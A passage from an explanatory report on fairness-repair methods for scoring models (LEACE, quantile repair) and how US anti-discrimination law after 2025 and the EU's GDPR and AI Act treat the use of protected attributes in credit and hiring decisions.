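The method that used S only in training could not get above 0.776. It also turned 43 admissions into rejections, and five of those applicants were women whose records resembled men's. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) develops this criticism, arguing that such a model favours applicants in sub-fields that more women have chosen in the past, such as human-computer interaction, and disadvantages those in machine learning. A woman who wants to enter a male-dominated sub-field is then worse off, so the method could reinforce the pattern it was meant to correct.

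Lipton and colleagues prove that using a separate cut-off for each group gives the best possible accuracy for any required disparate impact ratio. Once the share to accept from each group is fixed, the most accurate choice is to accept the people in that group with the highest probability of a positive label, which also preserves the ranking within the group. But the 1991 Act explicitly bars employers from using separate cut-offs on employment tests, however accurate they are.

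Outside that ban, Lipton and colleagues consider it debatable whether using S openly is legal, and they do not claim that it is always fair. They give the example of Asian students in the United States, who they say are over-represented in higher education and also face discrimination there. A repair that aimed for parity would lower those students' chances further.

### US federal policy since 2025

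Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (Federal Register, 2025), made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. President Trump signed it on 23 April 2025 and told agencies to make enforcing such liability a low priority. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so workers can still bring these claims under Title VII.

In its opinion of 9 June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel argues that Title VII applies only to practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. It would presume that aptitude tests and SAT scores are job-related, and would require workers to prove that any alternative is equally effective, taking cost into account. Under those terms, an employer could easily resist a demand for repaired data, because repair usually reduces accuracy somewhat.

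The opinion, which does not bind the courts, is a greater threat to methods that avoid using S at decision time. According to the Office, a neutral measure is intentional discrimination if the motive is to alter the racial balance. On that view, an employer could be liable for choosing LEACE, or for ranking applicants within their schools, if the aim was to bring racial groups closer together. The Office draws heavily on Justice Scalia's solo concurrence in *Ricci*. *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, by the law firm Husch Blackwell, summarises a reply from former leaders of the federal agencies, who object that the *Ricci* majority had already reconciled disparate impact with disparate treatment.

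The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, has also withdrawn a possible defence for employers who use S. Its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action let employers take race-conscious steps if their own analysis showed an actual or potential adverse impact. The EEOC rescinded the guidelines effective 6 July 2026, and Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026) warns that employers can no longer cite good-faith reliance on them as a defence.

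Two other EEOC plans concern how employers measure disparities. In July the EEOC (2026) proposed to stop requiring its standard workforce reports, which would remove one reason for employers to record race and sex. It also planned to rescind its interpretation of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, the source of the 80% rule. The National Law Review reported that the final rule was projected for November 2026, to take effect in January 2027.

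The federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. Its regulations allowed disparate-impact claims for almost 50 years, but the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) concluded in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) that the Act does not authorise them. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026. In *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig considers it unclear whether courts will agree with the CFPB.

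The new rule weakens a lender's legal reason to repair data but does not remove the legal risk of doing so. The CFPB explains that directly considering a protected characteristic when evaluating an application is typically disparate treatment. If the invented bank applied its repair to new applicants, a male full-time repair worker would have a 36% chance of being recorded in a less favourable row, while a woman in the same job would have none. He would have a strong complaint if he lost a loan as a result.

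Age is a partial exception. The Act lets lenders use statistically sound scoring systems that consider age, as long as they do not count it against elderly applicants. Quantile repair for age moves the younger and older groups towards each other, so it could lower an elderly borrower's score and break that condition.

Lenders have limited access to the protected attribute S. Regulation B (the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*) restricts the collection of protected information, but requires some collection for monitoring. One lawful way to use S had been to decide who qualifies for special purpose credit programmes, but the 2026 rule bars lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex for this purpose.

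Lenders still have some reason to measure disparities. Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* notes that the rule does not affect disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act or state law. Some industry groups therefore asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders may keep estimating applicants' groups from other data. The rule also still treats a neutral criterion as disparate treatment if a lender deliberately adopts it as a proxy for a protected attribute. A borrower could try to use this provision against a model that rewards the equivalent of long hair.

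### Rules in the European Union

In the EU, a producer may not be allowed to hold S. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, religion, health or sexual orientation, among other things, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. Sex and age are not on the list, so a producer who repairs data for either needs only an ordinary legal basis. Estimating ethnicity from names or postcodes does not avoid the prohibition, since the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that it also covers data that reveal a sensitive characteristic indirectly.

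Article 22 of the GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions with serious consequences, such as refusing a loan. Organisations may not base such decisions on these sensitive data without explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. A lender that used each applicant's ethnicity to calculate a repaired score would have to meet that condition.

As an exception, Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act lets providers of high-risk AI systems, which include most credit scoring and recruitment tools, process sensitive data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Providers must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also keep the sensitive data from other parties and delete it once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends.

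These conditions suit methods that need S only during fitting. A provider could fit LEACE, test the result with an auditor and then delete the ethnicity column. Quantile repair needs the ethnicity of every new applicant for as long as the system is in use, which is hard to reconcile with a duty to delete that data. The exception may not cover a producer who only alters and releases a dataset, because they do not provide an AI system.

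The European Commission tried to widen the exception in its proposal for the Digital Omnibus, the package that amended the AI Act in 2026. The proposal moved the exception to a new Article 4a and changed "strictly necessary" to "necessary". It also extended the exception to organisations that use AI systems, and to systems that are not high-risk. A bank that bought a scoring model could itself then process ethnicity data to correct the model. But the proposal kept the conditions on access and deletion, so it offered little help to methods that need S for every decision.
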